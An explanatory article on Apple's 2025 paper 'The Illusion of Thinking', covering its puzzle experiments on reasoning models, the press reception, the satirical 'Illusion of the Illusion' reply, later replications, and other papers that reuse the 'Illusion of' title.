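# "The Illusion of...": how Apple's 2025 paper title became a formula in arguments about AI

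## What did Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking" test and find?

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and four other Apple researchers, tests how well AI models that reason step by step solve puzzles of growing size. It was posted on 7 June 2025 and within days had drawn wide press coverage, a quarrel over whether AI systems reason at all, and a parody-titled reply, "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking". Other researchers have since used "The Illusion of" in the titles of papers on quite different claims about AI.

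The models at issue are large language models (LLMs), programs that produce text one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, and developers count a model's output limit in tokens. A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Companies usually market this procedure as "thinking". OpenAI's o1, released in autumn 2024, made the approach famous, and such models scored well above their predecessors on tests of mathematics and programming.

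Shojaee and colleagues distrusted those tests because competition problems circulate online, so a model's training data may contain the questions or the answers. This is called data contamination, and it inflates scores. In the team's own results on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, reasoning models and ordinary ones scored about the same when both could use the same number of tokens. The reasoning models led on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and led by more on the 2025 edition. They may have a real advantage on harder problems, or fewer of the newer problems may have leaked into the training data. Human contestants did better in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that the 2025 problems were easier, yet the models did worse on them. That looks like contamination, but the team could not settle the matter with competition problems, so they turned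 to puzzles.

### The experiment

Apple's team used four puzzles. Each has rules short enough to fit in the prompt, and an experimenter can make it harder by adding pieces while keeping everything else the same.

| Puzzle | Task | What N counts | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | Disks | 2^N − 1: 31 for five disks, 255 for eight |
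| Checker Jumping | Make red and blue checkers in a row change sides by sliding into the one gap or jumping over a checker of the other colour, never moving backwards | Checkers of each colour | (N + 1)² − 1: 35 for five of each |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across in a small boat; no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there | Actor and agent pairs | Roughly proportional to N: 11 for three pairs |
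| Blocks World | Rebuild two stacks of lettered blocks as a single stack that alternates between them | Blocks | Roughly proportional to N |

Most of the experiments used two matched pairs of models: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary counterpart V3. The team chose them because both companies let users read the reasoning traces. OpenAI did not, so the team used its o3-mini only in tests that didn't require reading a trace. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and the team collected 25 attempts from each model at every size of every puzzle. The results describe only these models, which all date from early 2025 or before.

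The prompt set out the rules and asked for a complete list of moves. A program written for each puzzle then simulated those moves. For Hanoi, it checked at each move that the peg numbers existed, that the source peg held a disk, that the disk being moved was on top, and that it would not land on a smaller one. It then compared the final position with the goal. The team did not ask for the shortest Hanoi solution, so the simulator accepted detours, but a single illegal move made the whole attempt fail, so a model that got 254 of 255 moves right scored the same as one that got none right.

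### The results

Apple's paper was a preprint, meaning it was posted publicly before or without peer review, and the team has since revised it. In the first version, which journalists read, accuracy followed a broadly consistent pattern as the puzzles grew. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models were more accurate. Past a certain size, both kinds scored zero, though the reasoning models reached that point on slightly larger puzzles. The team called this drop an accuracy collapse.

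The models' reasoning traces grew longer as the puzzles got larger, until the models neared the point of collapse. The traces then got shorter, although they were far below the 64,000-token limit. Shojaee and colleagues called this counterintuitive and interpreted it as a limit on how far extra thinking can help. Several journalists wrote that the models were giving up, but the measurement is only a token count, and a shorter trace could have more than one cause.

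The team also extracted every candidate solution from Claude's reasoning traces and checked it in the simulators. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right answer early and then kept producing wrong ones, which researchers call overthinking. On harder puzzles, it produced wrong candidates first and found the right one late. On puzzles past the point where accuracy collapsed, none of the candidates were right.

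Two further results are harder to explain. In one test, the team put a full algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt as pseudocode, so the model only had to follow it. That should take far less work than finding a method, but performance did not improve, and the collapse came at roughly the same number of disks. The first version of the paper reports this test only for Hanoi; the revision adds Checker Jumping, with the same outcome. The other result concerns Claude with thinking on, which solved five-disk Hanoi, a 31-move puzzle, almost every time. With ten disks, its first error often came only around move 100. But it could not solve River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and went wrong after about the fourth.

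So the length of the solution alone cannot explain the results. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that River Crossing puzzles with more than two pairs are scarce on the web, so the models had seen few of them in training. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it and had no access to Claude's training data.

### Measurements, conclusions and the title

The team measured how often a complete list of moves was legal and reached the goal, how many tokens came before the list, and where the first mistake occurred. They drew a broader conclusion, writing that the findings "suggest that current approaches may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". In the introduction, they made a similar claim without "suggest" or "may", writing that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks".

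Both sentences assume that a wrong list of moves shows faulty reasoning, but occasional random slips could also produce one. A solver that gets each move right 99 times in 100 will finish a 31-move puzzle about 73% of the time and a 255-move puzzle about 8% of the time, with no change in how it works. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found the same collapse on a variant of Hanoi with shuffled disk labels, and attributed it to an accumulation of small random errors because a formula for such errors fitted the curve. Random slips do not obviously explain why a model goes wrong at move four of River Crossing, so that result is better evidence for Apple's claim of a deeper weakness. Critics also objected to the token limit and the design of the larger River Crossing puzzles. *The Illusion of Thinking* concedes in its limitations section that puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning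 tasks".

The word "illusion" appears only in the paper's title. "Pattern matching", the phrase many readers took away, appears in the first version's introduction as half of a question about whether these models reason in a general way or use different forms of pattern matching. The experiments record where the models stop succeeding, and none was designed to answer that question. Showing that thinking is an illusion would require an account of real thinking and a test that distinguishes it from apparent thinking, and the paper has neither.

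The paper comes closest to the title's idea at the end of its abstract. In the version on Apple's site, Shojaee and colleagues finish by "raising crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities", where "true" hints at a false kind. The revised preprint drops "crucial" and "true" but keeps the title.

Iman Mirzadeh, a co-lead author, went further than the paper. In a private message that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published, Mirzadeh told him that the models' "process is not logical and intelligent". Mirzadeh based this on the models' reasoning traces and on their failure to do better when given the solution algorithm, and added that the team was not holding the models to a standard that humans would fail. His claim is much closer to the title than anything in the paper's conclusion, which suggests that the title was not just marketing.

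### First reception

Many readers skipped the paper's hedges. In a widely shared post quoted by the technology news site VentureBeat, Ruben Hassid, the founder of a firm that sells an AI writing tool, wrote that "Apple just proved" that reasoning models "don't actually reason at all". By 9 June, BGR had made the same claim in a headline, *Breakthrough Apple study shows advanced reasoning AI doesn’t actually reason at all* (2025). MacRumors (2025) reported as the paper's main takeaway that the models rely on "sophisticated pattern matching rather than genuine reasoning capabilities", which the introduction had raised as a question. Graham Turner, on the site Digit, treated the title as a result, telling readers that the reasoning abilities of today's best models may be "nothing more than an elaborate illusion".

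Some of the reporting was careless in plainer ways. BGR listed o1, Gemini and GPT-4 among the models that Apple had tested, and Live Science's *Cutting-edge AI models from OpenAI and DeepSeek undergo 'complete collapse'* had o1, o3 and Gemini. The paper has results for none of them. Its introduction does name o1, o3 and Gemini as examples of reasoning models, which may be where the mistake began. Live Science also quoted Andriy Burkov, an AI author, who praised Apple for having "proved through peer-reviewed publications" that LLMs share the limits of other neural networks. The new paper had not been through peer review at the time. (Burkov may have had in mind an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, which had.)

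The Australian magazine Information Age, by contrast, reported only the collapse and what Apple's researchers had written about it. Marcus Mendes, in 9to5Mac's *Apple’s LLM study draws an important distinction about reasoning models*, complained that the reactions made it seem as if the paper had toppled the whole LLM industry, which he called "far from true", though one of his own subheadings reads "Pattern matching, not problem solving". Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, wrote on LinkedIn that the "conclusions are being vastly overstated", according to Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* (2025). Others suspected that Apple was disparaging the technology because it lagged behind its rivals in AI. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos joked that Apple's new AI strategy was "to prove it doesn't exist". The paper had come out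 just before Apple's annual developer conference.

Gary Marcus made the most widely read case for the paper's importance in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, a post that had well over 150,000 readers by Marcus's own count in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise within the range of examples they trained on and break down outside it. Reasoning models were supposed to fix this problem. Marcus argues that if they still fail at the Tower of Hanoi, which Herbert Simon solved with an AI program in 1957 and for which anyone can download working code, they have not fixed it, and the chance that such models will lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) looks "truly remote". In a follow-up, *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus was slightly milder, writing that the paper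 cast "serious doubt" on whether LLMs could get there on their own.

Marcus conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, and that Apple had not tested any people for comparison. He answered that we build computers to escape such limits, and that an AI worth the name should combine human adaptability with a machine's reliability. That is a fair standard for engineers, but it shifts the question from reasoning to reliability. A pocket calculator is reliable and does not reason, and losing track at disk eight doesn't show that a person can't reason. Hanoi is also not the best example of a model straying outside its training data, because there is so much about it on the web. River Crossing would have been a better one.

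Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes a well-known blog about LLMs, thought the paper had received "way more attention than it warranted". In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, a short post of 15 June that links to Marcus's essay of the same name, he described the paper as a more thorough version of the old trick questions that trip up language models. He thought it had become famous because its title caught the eye of people who already believed LLMs to be "over-hyped junk". Willison cared only whether LLMs are useful once one knows their limits, not whether they lead to general intelligence, and he found them useful.

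Willison admitted in the same post that he had only skimmed the paper, so his post is better evidence of the reception than of the experiment. He is at least partly right about the reception, since Turner's phrase "elaborate illusion" almost certainly came from the title. The headlines about models that do not really reason are less clear evidence of the title's influence. A hurried journalist could have drawn them from the paper's conclusion, with its "fundamental barriers", and a paper from Apple in the week of its developer conference would have made news even under a duller title.

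## What did the "Illusion of the Illusion" replies get right and wrong?

The most widely shared reply was a short preprint dated 10 June 2025, three days after Apple's. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) lists two authors, C. Opus of Anthropic and A. Lawsen of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. C. Opus is Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's language models, and Alex Lawsen had it write the paper. The paper attributes Apple's results to flaws in the experiment: the Hanoi answers were too long for the models' output limits, and some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. It also reports that models did well when Lawsen asked for a program instead of a list of moves.

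Lawsen meant it as a joke, and the text contains hints of this. The acknowledgements thank two other AI models, along with "all of the people who pointed out the parentheses mismatch". The reference to Apple's paper gives the catalogue number of a different paper, DeepSeek's report on R1, though this may be an honest mistake by Claude. Many readers missed the hints. On 16 June the technology site Fudzilla (2025) reported that Apple's paper was faulty "according to a top boffin", meaning Lawsen.

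By that day Lawsen had already admitted in an essay, *When Your Joke Paper Goes Viral*, that the paper was a joke. Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, quotes Lawsen's account of a researcher telling him that conference reviewers regularly receive submissions of about this quality. His satire was "indistinguishable from what many people are aiming to pass off as legit". The Decoder quotes him calling the experience "kind of scary".

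The confession reached fewer people than the joke. Marcus complained that people were still sharing the reply as a real rebuttal. In November, Hongsup Shin (2025) wrote up a discussion of Apple's paper for the Austin ML Journal Club and described the reply as the work of Anthropic researchers. He posted a correction six days later, after a colleague at Anthropic pointed out the error. The title page makes that an easy mistake. Shin added that the satire had worked because many researchers shared its concerns, so they are worth checking one by one.

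The preprint also has two versions. arXiv, which hosts it, doesn't allow an AI program to be listed as an author, so the second version names only Lawsen. That version also has a plainer title and corrects the calculation that the objection about output limits depends on.

### The output limit

In the first version, Opus and Lawsen assumed that Apple's format made a model write out the whole sequence of moves again at every step. The number of tokens would then grow with the square of the number of moves, so at five tokens a move, a puzzle with N disks would need about 5 × (2^N − 1)² tokens. By their estimate, the largest puzzle that Claude and DeepSeek's R1 could finish had seven or eight disks. Apple saw the collapse at almost exactly that size, which made the objection look decisive.

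The formula should not include the square, because Apple's prompt asks for one complete list as the final answer. The arithmetic is also wrong. By this formula, seven disks would take about 81,000 tokens, which is over the 64,000-token limit, so the largest puzzle that fits should have had six disks. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues also report that R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of attempts, though by the first version's formula a solution would have taken about 325,000 tokens.

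Lawsen's second version counts ten tokens a move and writes each move once:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens at ten a move | Share of the 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

The limit therefore makes success impossible with 13 or more disks, and Apple should not have counted those failures as evidence about reasoning. But the limit does not explain the collapse near eight disks, and the second version concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. The reasoning trace also uses up tokens, and Apple's prompt told the models to write out a complete list of moves for every candidate solution, so a model that wrote the 12-disk list twice would run out of room. With eight disks, it would have room for about 25 lists.

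The correction had limited effect. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), posted in October, still repeats the squared estimate. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), three Pfizer employees writing in a personal capacity, make a different mistake in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*. They count eight tokens a move and correctly find that solutions reach the limit at about 13 disks, but then write that this matches the failure points Apple reported, which were about five disks lower.

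Shojaee and colleagues answer the objection in an appendix to the revision. They dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, and they note that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically comes at around move 40 of 255, only about 400 tokens into the list. A model that had run out of space would stop partway through a legal sequence, so a lack of space would not explain putting a large disk on a small one at move 40.

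A subtler form of the objection is that models deliberately cut an answer short when the full version would be very long. Opus and Lawsen cite a user on X who had caught a model writing, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This could well be part of why reasoning traces get shorter on the largest puzzles. Lawrence Chan of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, called it "evidence of good judgment", according to The Decoder. But this objection doesn't explain illegal moves either, since a model that stops on purpose leaves a list that is unfinished but otherwise correct.

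In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether answer length explained the failures. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the Tower of Hanoi in instalments, with each prompt asking for only the next few moves from the current position, so no single answer was long. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and began to struggle at four disks, often moving disks back and forth legally without making progress. The experiment was small, with one model and ten attempts per size, but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the answers were simply too long.

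Apple's team also replied to critics who blamed the collapse on random sampling. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Shojaee and colleagues ran R1 at temperature zero, where it always takes the likeliest token, and it collapsed at eight disks, one disk earlier than with random sampling. They conclude that sampling is not the main cause. That is reasonable, but the collapse could still be an accumulation of small errors. If the likeliest token is wrong at even a few of the 255 moves, a run at temperature zero will fail every time.

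### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

Opus and Lawsen were right about River Crossing. When the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the first version of Apple's paper included such puzzles and counted every attempt at them as a failure. A short search program would have caught the mistake.

The joke paper then overreaches by claiming that the models scored zero "for correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but it gives no example of a model doing so. Even if a model had called a puzzle unsolvable, that would be weak evidence that it had recognized the problem, because Khan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini, working without tools, repeatedly called solvable puzzles "logically impossible".

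Apple's revision drops the puzzles with six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues do not say outright that these had no solution. They write that at this size the puzzle needs a four-person boat, which "fundamentally changes the problem structure" and makes it less suitable for testing planning. This is a rather coy admission of error, but their defence of the remaining result is sound. The models they tested mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

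Opus and Lawsen also object that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. In Hanoi, a solver who knows the procedure never has to choose between moves, whereas River Crossing requires a search and is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the puzzles grow. The general point is good and helps explain how a model can get 100 moves into Hanoi but only four into River Crossing. However, NP-hardness concerns large puzzles. With three pairs, the six people and the boat can each be on either of two banks, which makes at most 128 arrangements, and the rules forbid many of them.

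A newer result is stronger evidence against Apple's claim. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, and it had little trouble with two-person boats, the kind Apple used for three pairs. So the failure at three pairs seems specific to the models Apple chose rather than common to reasoning models. Gemini's hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat.

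Gemini also solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which the paper says would challenge people. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two pairs can row over and one pair can row back, repeatedly, until everyone is across. Nobody is ever separated from their agent, and the solver has almost nothing to keep track of during the 197 crossings. In Hanoi the next move also follows from a simple rule, but the solver has to know where every disk is, which may be why the same model completes 197 crossings but fails at 255 disk moves.

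### Programs instead of move lists

For the joke paper's own experiment, Opus and Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for the 15-disk Hanoi solution as a function in Lua, a small programming language. They report "very high accuracy" across the models, all in under 5,000 tokens, but give no accuracy figures. They admit in a footnote that they ran too few trials for a highly powered statistical sample.

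More trials would not have helped much. The recursive solution to Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model can reproduce it from memory. Writing the program therefore doesn't show that the model can follow the method for 255 moves. Apple's team had already put the algorithm in the prompt and seen no improvement, which suggests that the models struggled to carry out the procedure, not to find it. However, Shin notes that the prompt said only that the model "can" use the algorithm, so some attempts may have ignored it.

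Khan and colleagues make a better case for programs. They argue that Apple forced the models to act as "human simulators", writing out steps that any sensible problem-solver would give to a computer. Without tools, o4-mini failed at every River Crossing puzzle beyond the trivial ones, but with a Python interpreter it solved puzzles of up to five pairs by searching through the possible moves. On 20 pairs with a four-person boat, its first plan failed in a simulation it ran, so it switched to one that moved people in couples, which worked. GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model with the same tool, also began with a bad plan but never detected the error.

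This evidence comes from a handful of ChatGPT conversations. The 20-pair puzzle is the easy back-and-forth kind, so Khan and colleagues were mistaken to present it as far beyond the point where the models had collapsed. Still, o4-mini found and fixed its own error, and Apple's simulators don't allow that kind of feedback because they accept only a finished list of moves. Chan argued more broadly that language models shouldn't be judged without a code interpreter, since people use chatbots that come with one.

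Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to study how models reach their answers, not just whether the answers are right. Code for these puzzles is almost certainly in the training data, so a model with an interpreter could succeed without working anything out. They compare their experiment to a calculus exam, where the teacher already knows the integral and wants to see whether the student can find it by hand. This seems a reasonable justification, but it limits the conclusions to what models do unaided.

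Apple's team also invokes the Chinese room in its reply, but the example works against the team's argument. In this thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, a person answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding a word. Apple's team takes it to show that one can use a tool without understanding. But the person in the room is following written rules by hand, step by step, which is what Apple asked the models to do when it gave them the algorithm. If Searle is right, a perfect score on that test would not have shown understanding either.

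### The third reply

"The Illusion of the Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking", credited to G. Pro and V. Dantas, appeared within about ten days of the joke paper. "G. Pro" is presumably Google's Gemini Pro, as "C. Opus" was Claude Opus. The circulating copy has only an arXiv submission number, which the site issues before accepting a paper, so it may never have been listed there.

Economist Writing Every Day's *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (2025) reprints the abstract by "Pro and Dantas" and takes it seriously, even asking whether they believe that language models can reason. According to the abstract, the collapse was "an illusion created by experimental constraints", but Apple had noticed a real "brittleness in sustained, high-fidelity, step-by-step execution". It also says that asking for a program tests a different ability from asking for the moves.

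On that last point, and on brittleness, the third reply was closer to the truth than the joke it answered. But it overstates how much of the collapse the joke explains. The experimental constraints account only for the failures at 13 or more disks and at six or more pairs, and the models were already failing well below those sizes.

### Later models on the same puzzles

In the most striking later result, a system built on a language model solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, making all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that is not a reasoning model.

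The team, most of them at the technology company Cognizant, broke the job into single moves. For each move, the model was given the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the position after it. The system repeated each question until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It threw away answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because those were more often wrong. If a single answer is wrong one time in a thousand, and the errors are independent, a wrong answer will get three votes ahead about once in a billion steps. The errors were not perfectly independent (one step needed 18 rounds of voting), but they were close enough for the method to work.

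The run doesn't settle whether language models reason, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and an outside program kept track of the disks. They decline to draw a conclusion on that question themselves. Their preliminary measurements may matter more, because the error rate stayed about the same regardless of the number of disks when each move was posed as a new question. That counts against Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' explanation of their own Hanoi result, that large configurations are intrinsically too complex for the model. It fits better with a model that can produce the right move at each step but sometimes makes an error that nothing corrects.

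The pattern persists in newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro stayed accurate on River Crossing. Across the whole set, though, accuracy dropped sharply past a certain puzzle size, often by more than half. Doing well on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others.

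The paper treats a sudden drop as a sign of pattern matching, on the theory that genuine reasoning would decline gradually. But its description of Hanoi notes that a small, constant chance of error at each move would also produce a sharp collapse. The two claims are hard to reconcile, and the second is safer.

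## What did later "Illusion of" papers call an illusion?

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) disputes the view that each new generation of LLMs improves less than the last and so may not repay its cost. Its argument starts from a small chance of error at each step, which Utsho and colleagues also mention in describing Hanoi. The title is counter-debunking, meaning that it calls a sceptical finding about AI an illusion. Most of the other papers that reuse Apple's phrase have debunking titles, which call a claimed ability or advance an illusion. Some of these papers question what models can do, and others question the tests that make models look good.

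### Small errors and long tasks

Sinha and colleagues begin with some arithmetic. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, the steps are independent, and any error ruins the task. The chance of completing t steps is then p^t. Setting p^t equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the length that the model completes half the time:

t = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Gain on the row above | Steps completed half the time |
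|---|---|---|
| 90% | | about 7 |
| 99% | 9 points | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 points | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.09 points | 6,931 |

When p is close to 1, the length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Going from 99% to 99.9% looks like diminishing returns on a test of single questions, but it lets a model complete tasks about ten times as long. Pessimists had used the same arithmetic before. Sinha and colleagues compare their assumptions to those in a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which included a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

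In their abstract, Sinha and colleagues write of "exponential improvements" in task length. But in the formula, length grows hyperbolically, in proportion to one divided by the error rate. Length grows exponentially over time only if the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals. By early 2025, METR had measured a similar trend, with the length of software tasks that leading models finish half the time doubling about every seven months. The formula shows that such a trend is compatible with ever smaller gains in accuracy, but it gives no reason to expect the trend to last.

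It also leaves out cost, though people who talk about diminishing returns usually mean returns on spending. Suppose, for illustration, that halving the error rate takes ten times as much computing power. Then each doubling of task length requires ten times the spending. Returns on spending still diminish unless a task twice as long is worth at least ten times as much. Sinha and colleagues are more careful in their introduction than in their title, writing only that further investment "might be worth the cost" if task length indicates economic value.

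The experiments measure long-horizon execution, the ability to carry out many steps in a row without an error that spoils the result. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs 100 five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total, a task that involves no planning. If "alone" stands for 46 and "doubt" for −64, the total after those two words is −18.

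The team first tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, without letting them write a reasoning trace. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge. This is the team's best evidence that larger models improve in ways that short tests miss.

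Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. This could have been because the conversation was getting longer or because the models could see their own earlier mistakes. To find out which, the team replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models were still nearly perfect with an error-free history, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it happens because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and another wrong total is a likely continuation of a history full of them.

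Reasoning models did not show this self-conditioning. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. This may be because they could not see their old reasoning traces and did not refer back to earlier answers in their new ones. Self-conditioning is therefore a doubtful explanation for the collapse of the reasoning models Apple tested. However, those models had to write a whole list of moves in one answer, with every earlier move in view, and the running-total experiment did not test that.

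In another version of the task, the model received all the words at once. The team looked for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time:

| Model | Steps in one answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors were constant and independent, these lengths would mean that GPT-5 made about one error in 9,800 steps and Gemini one in 540. Their accuracy per step would be 99.99% and 99.8%, a difference few short tests would detect. The exact lengths are uncertain, because the team could afford only 20 to 50 runs for each leading model. The contrast between DeepSeek's V3 and R1, the same pair Apple had used, is clearer. V3, answering directly, could not manage even four steps, while R1 managed more than 100. The text R1 writes before it answers helps it a great deal on this task.

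Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments contradict the formula's assumptions of constant accuracy and independent errors. Accuracy falls as a run gets longer, and one error can make the next more likely. Both effects make the formula too optimistic, though it is too pessimistic for a model that notices and repairs its mistakes. Real tasks also mix easy and hard steps, and if a model nearly always gets one step wrong, better accuracy on the others will hardly help. Sinha and colleagues concede that success at their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

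Sinha and colleagues cite Apple's paper and argue against it. They say that a model that follows the right procedure for many moves already has the plan, so its eventual mistake is one of execution and "should not be misinterpreted as the inability to reason". This argument fits Apple's Hanoi test with the algorithm supplied, but not Claude's early mistakes in River Crossing. Their own definition also blurs the distinction between reasoning and execution. They define a reasoning task as one that requires planning the steps and then executing them, so a model that cannot execute a long plan fails at a reasoning task.

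### Changing course in the middle of an answer

Reasoning models sometimes interrupt themselves with a phrase like "Wait, let's re-evaluate" and try a different approach. DeepSeek highlighted such "aha moments" in its report on R1, and they look like evidence that a model can notice its own mistakes. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether these changes of approach are associated with better answers.

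They trained small open models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Most of the work used a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, trained separately on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour. They saved copies of the models during training and collected more than a million reasoning traces. GPT-4o then marked the traces in which a model had switched from one approach to another. Its labels for the mathematics traces agreed well with human annotators' labels.

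Only about 6% of all traces contained a change of course. For the smallest model, 2.57% of the traces with a change ended in a correct answer, against 16.44% of the others. This comparison is badly skewed. About 83% of the changes came from Rush Hour, where the model solved almost nothing whether it changed course or not. The separate results are less uniform:

| Task | Correct with a change of course | Correct without one |
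|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Cryptic crosswords | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Rush Hour | almost 0% | almost 0% |

Harder problems may also prompt more changes of course, which would lower the accuracy of traces containing them even if changing course did no harm. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro controlled for this by comparing attempts at the same problem. The gap in mathematics shrank from 18 percentage points to about 8, and the advantage in crosswords was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. But even on a single problem, a model may be more likely to reconsider when an attempt is already going badly. Changing course could then rescue a few of those attempts and still be associated with a higher rate of wrong answers.

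The pair also ran every question a second time, with an added sentence telling the model to reconsider. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second run changed 50,574 answers from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. The added sentence made little difference on crosswords and almost none on Rush Hour. So these models can benefit from reconsidering, at least in mathematics, but they seldom reconsider usefully on their own.

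The result is worthwhile but much narrower than the title suggests. Most of the evidence comes from one very small model. The figures for R1, the model that prompted the question, are inconsistent. It changed course in no more than 0.25% of its traces according to the text, but in 4.96% according to a table. The training and testing prompts also encouraged reconsideration. The crossword prompt told the model to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" if a check failed, so some of the supposedly spontaneous changes may have come from following instructions. And a model could change its approach without announcing it, as d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro point out. They write that their findings concern "statistical behavior, not human-like cognition", which leaves little support for a claim about insight. They cite Apple's paper only in passing, in a sentence on whether abilities that seem to appear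 suddenly are real or result from how researchers test for them.

### Scores that flatter

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), by researchers at Wroclaw University of Science and Technology and two other universities, questions how hallucination detectors are tested. An LLM hallucinates when it gives a fluent but false answer, and a detector tries to flag such answers, often by measuring how uncertain the model was. Testing a detector requires knowing which answers were false. Many researchers decide this with ROUGE, a word-overlap score that Chin-Yew Lin designed for judging summaries. They count an answer as a hallucination if it shares too few words with the reference answer.

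ROUGE penalises long answers. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is the city of Paris". Only one of the nine words matches, so the answer scores 0.2. That is below the usual cut-off of 0.3, so this correct answer counts as a hallucination. When people checked 200 answers, they agreed with only 40% of the hallucinations marked by ROUGE, compared with 74% of those marked by GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The sample deliberately included answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE probably does better on ordinary answers.

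The Wroclaw team then retested six detectors, using GPT-4o-mini instead of ROUGE to judge the answers. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random false answer as more suspicious than a random true one, so guessing scores 0.5. The largest drop was from 0.852 to 0.584, for a detector based on the probability the model assigned to its own words. The abstract calls this a 45.9% drop, which divides the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the starting score, as is usual, gives 31%. Neither percentage is very informative, because neither accounts for the 0.5 that guessing scores. The detector lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

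This was a result for one model, Mistral, on one set of questions. All six detectors did worse on Mistral on average, but on Llama, the other model tested, three did worse and three did slightly or clearly better. The conclusion nonetheless refers to "steep performance drops across all methods". Some of the progress held up under the new scoring, since semantic entropy, a detection method from 2024, still beat a related method from 2021 on both models.

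The stronger criticism is that measuring the average length of several answers to a question worked about as well as some elaborate detectors, because false answers tended to be longer. On Mistral, with sample answers in the prompt, average length beat every detector except semantic entropy, though it did less well on Llama. *The Illusion of Progress* does not cite Apple, and the "progress" in its title means progress in hallucination detection.

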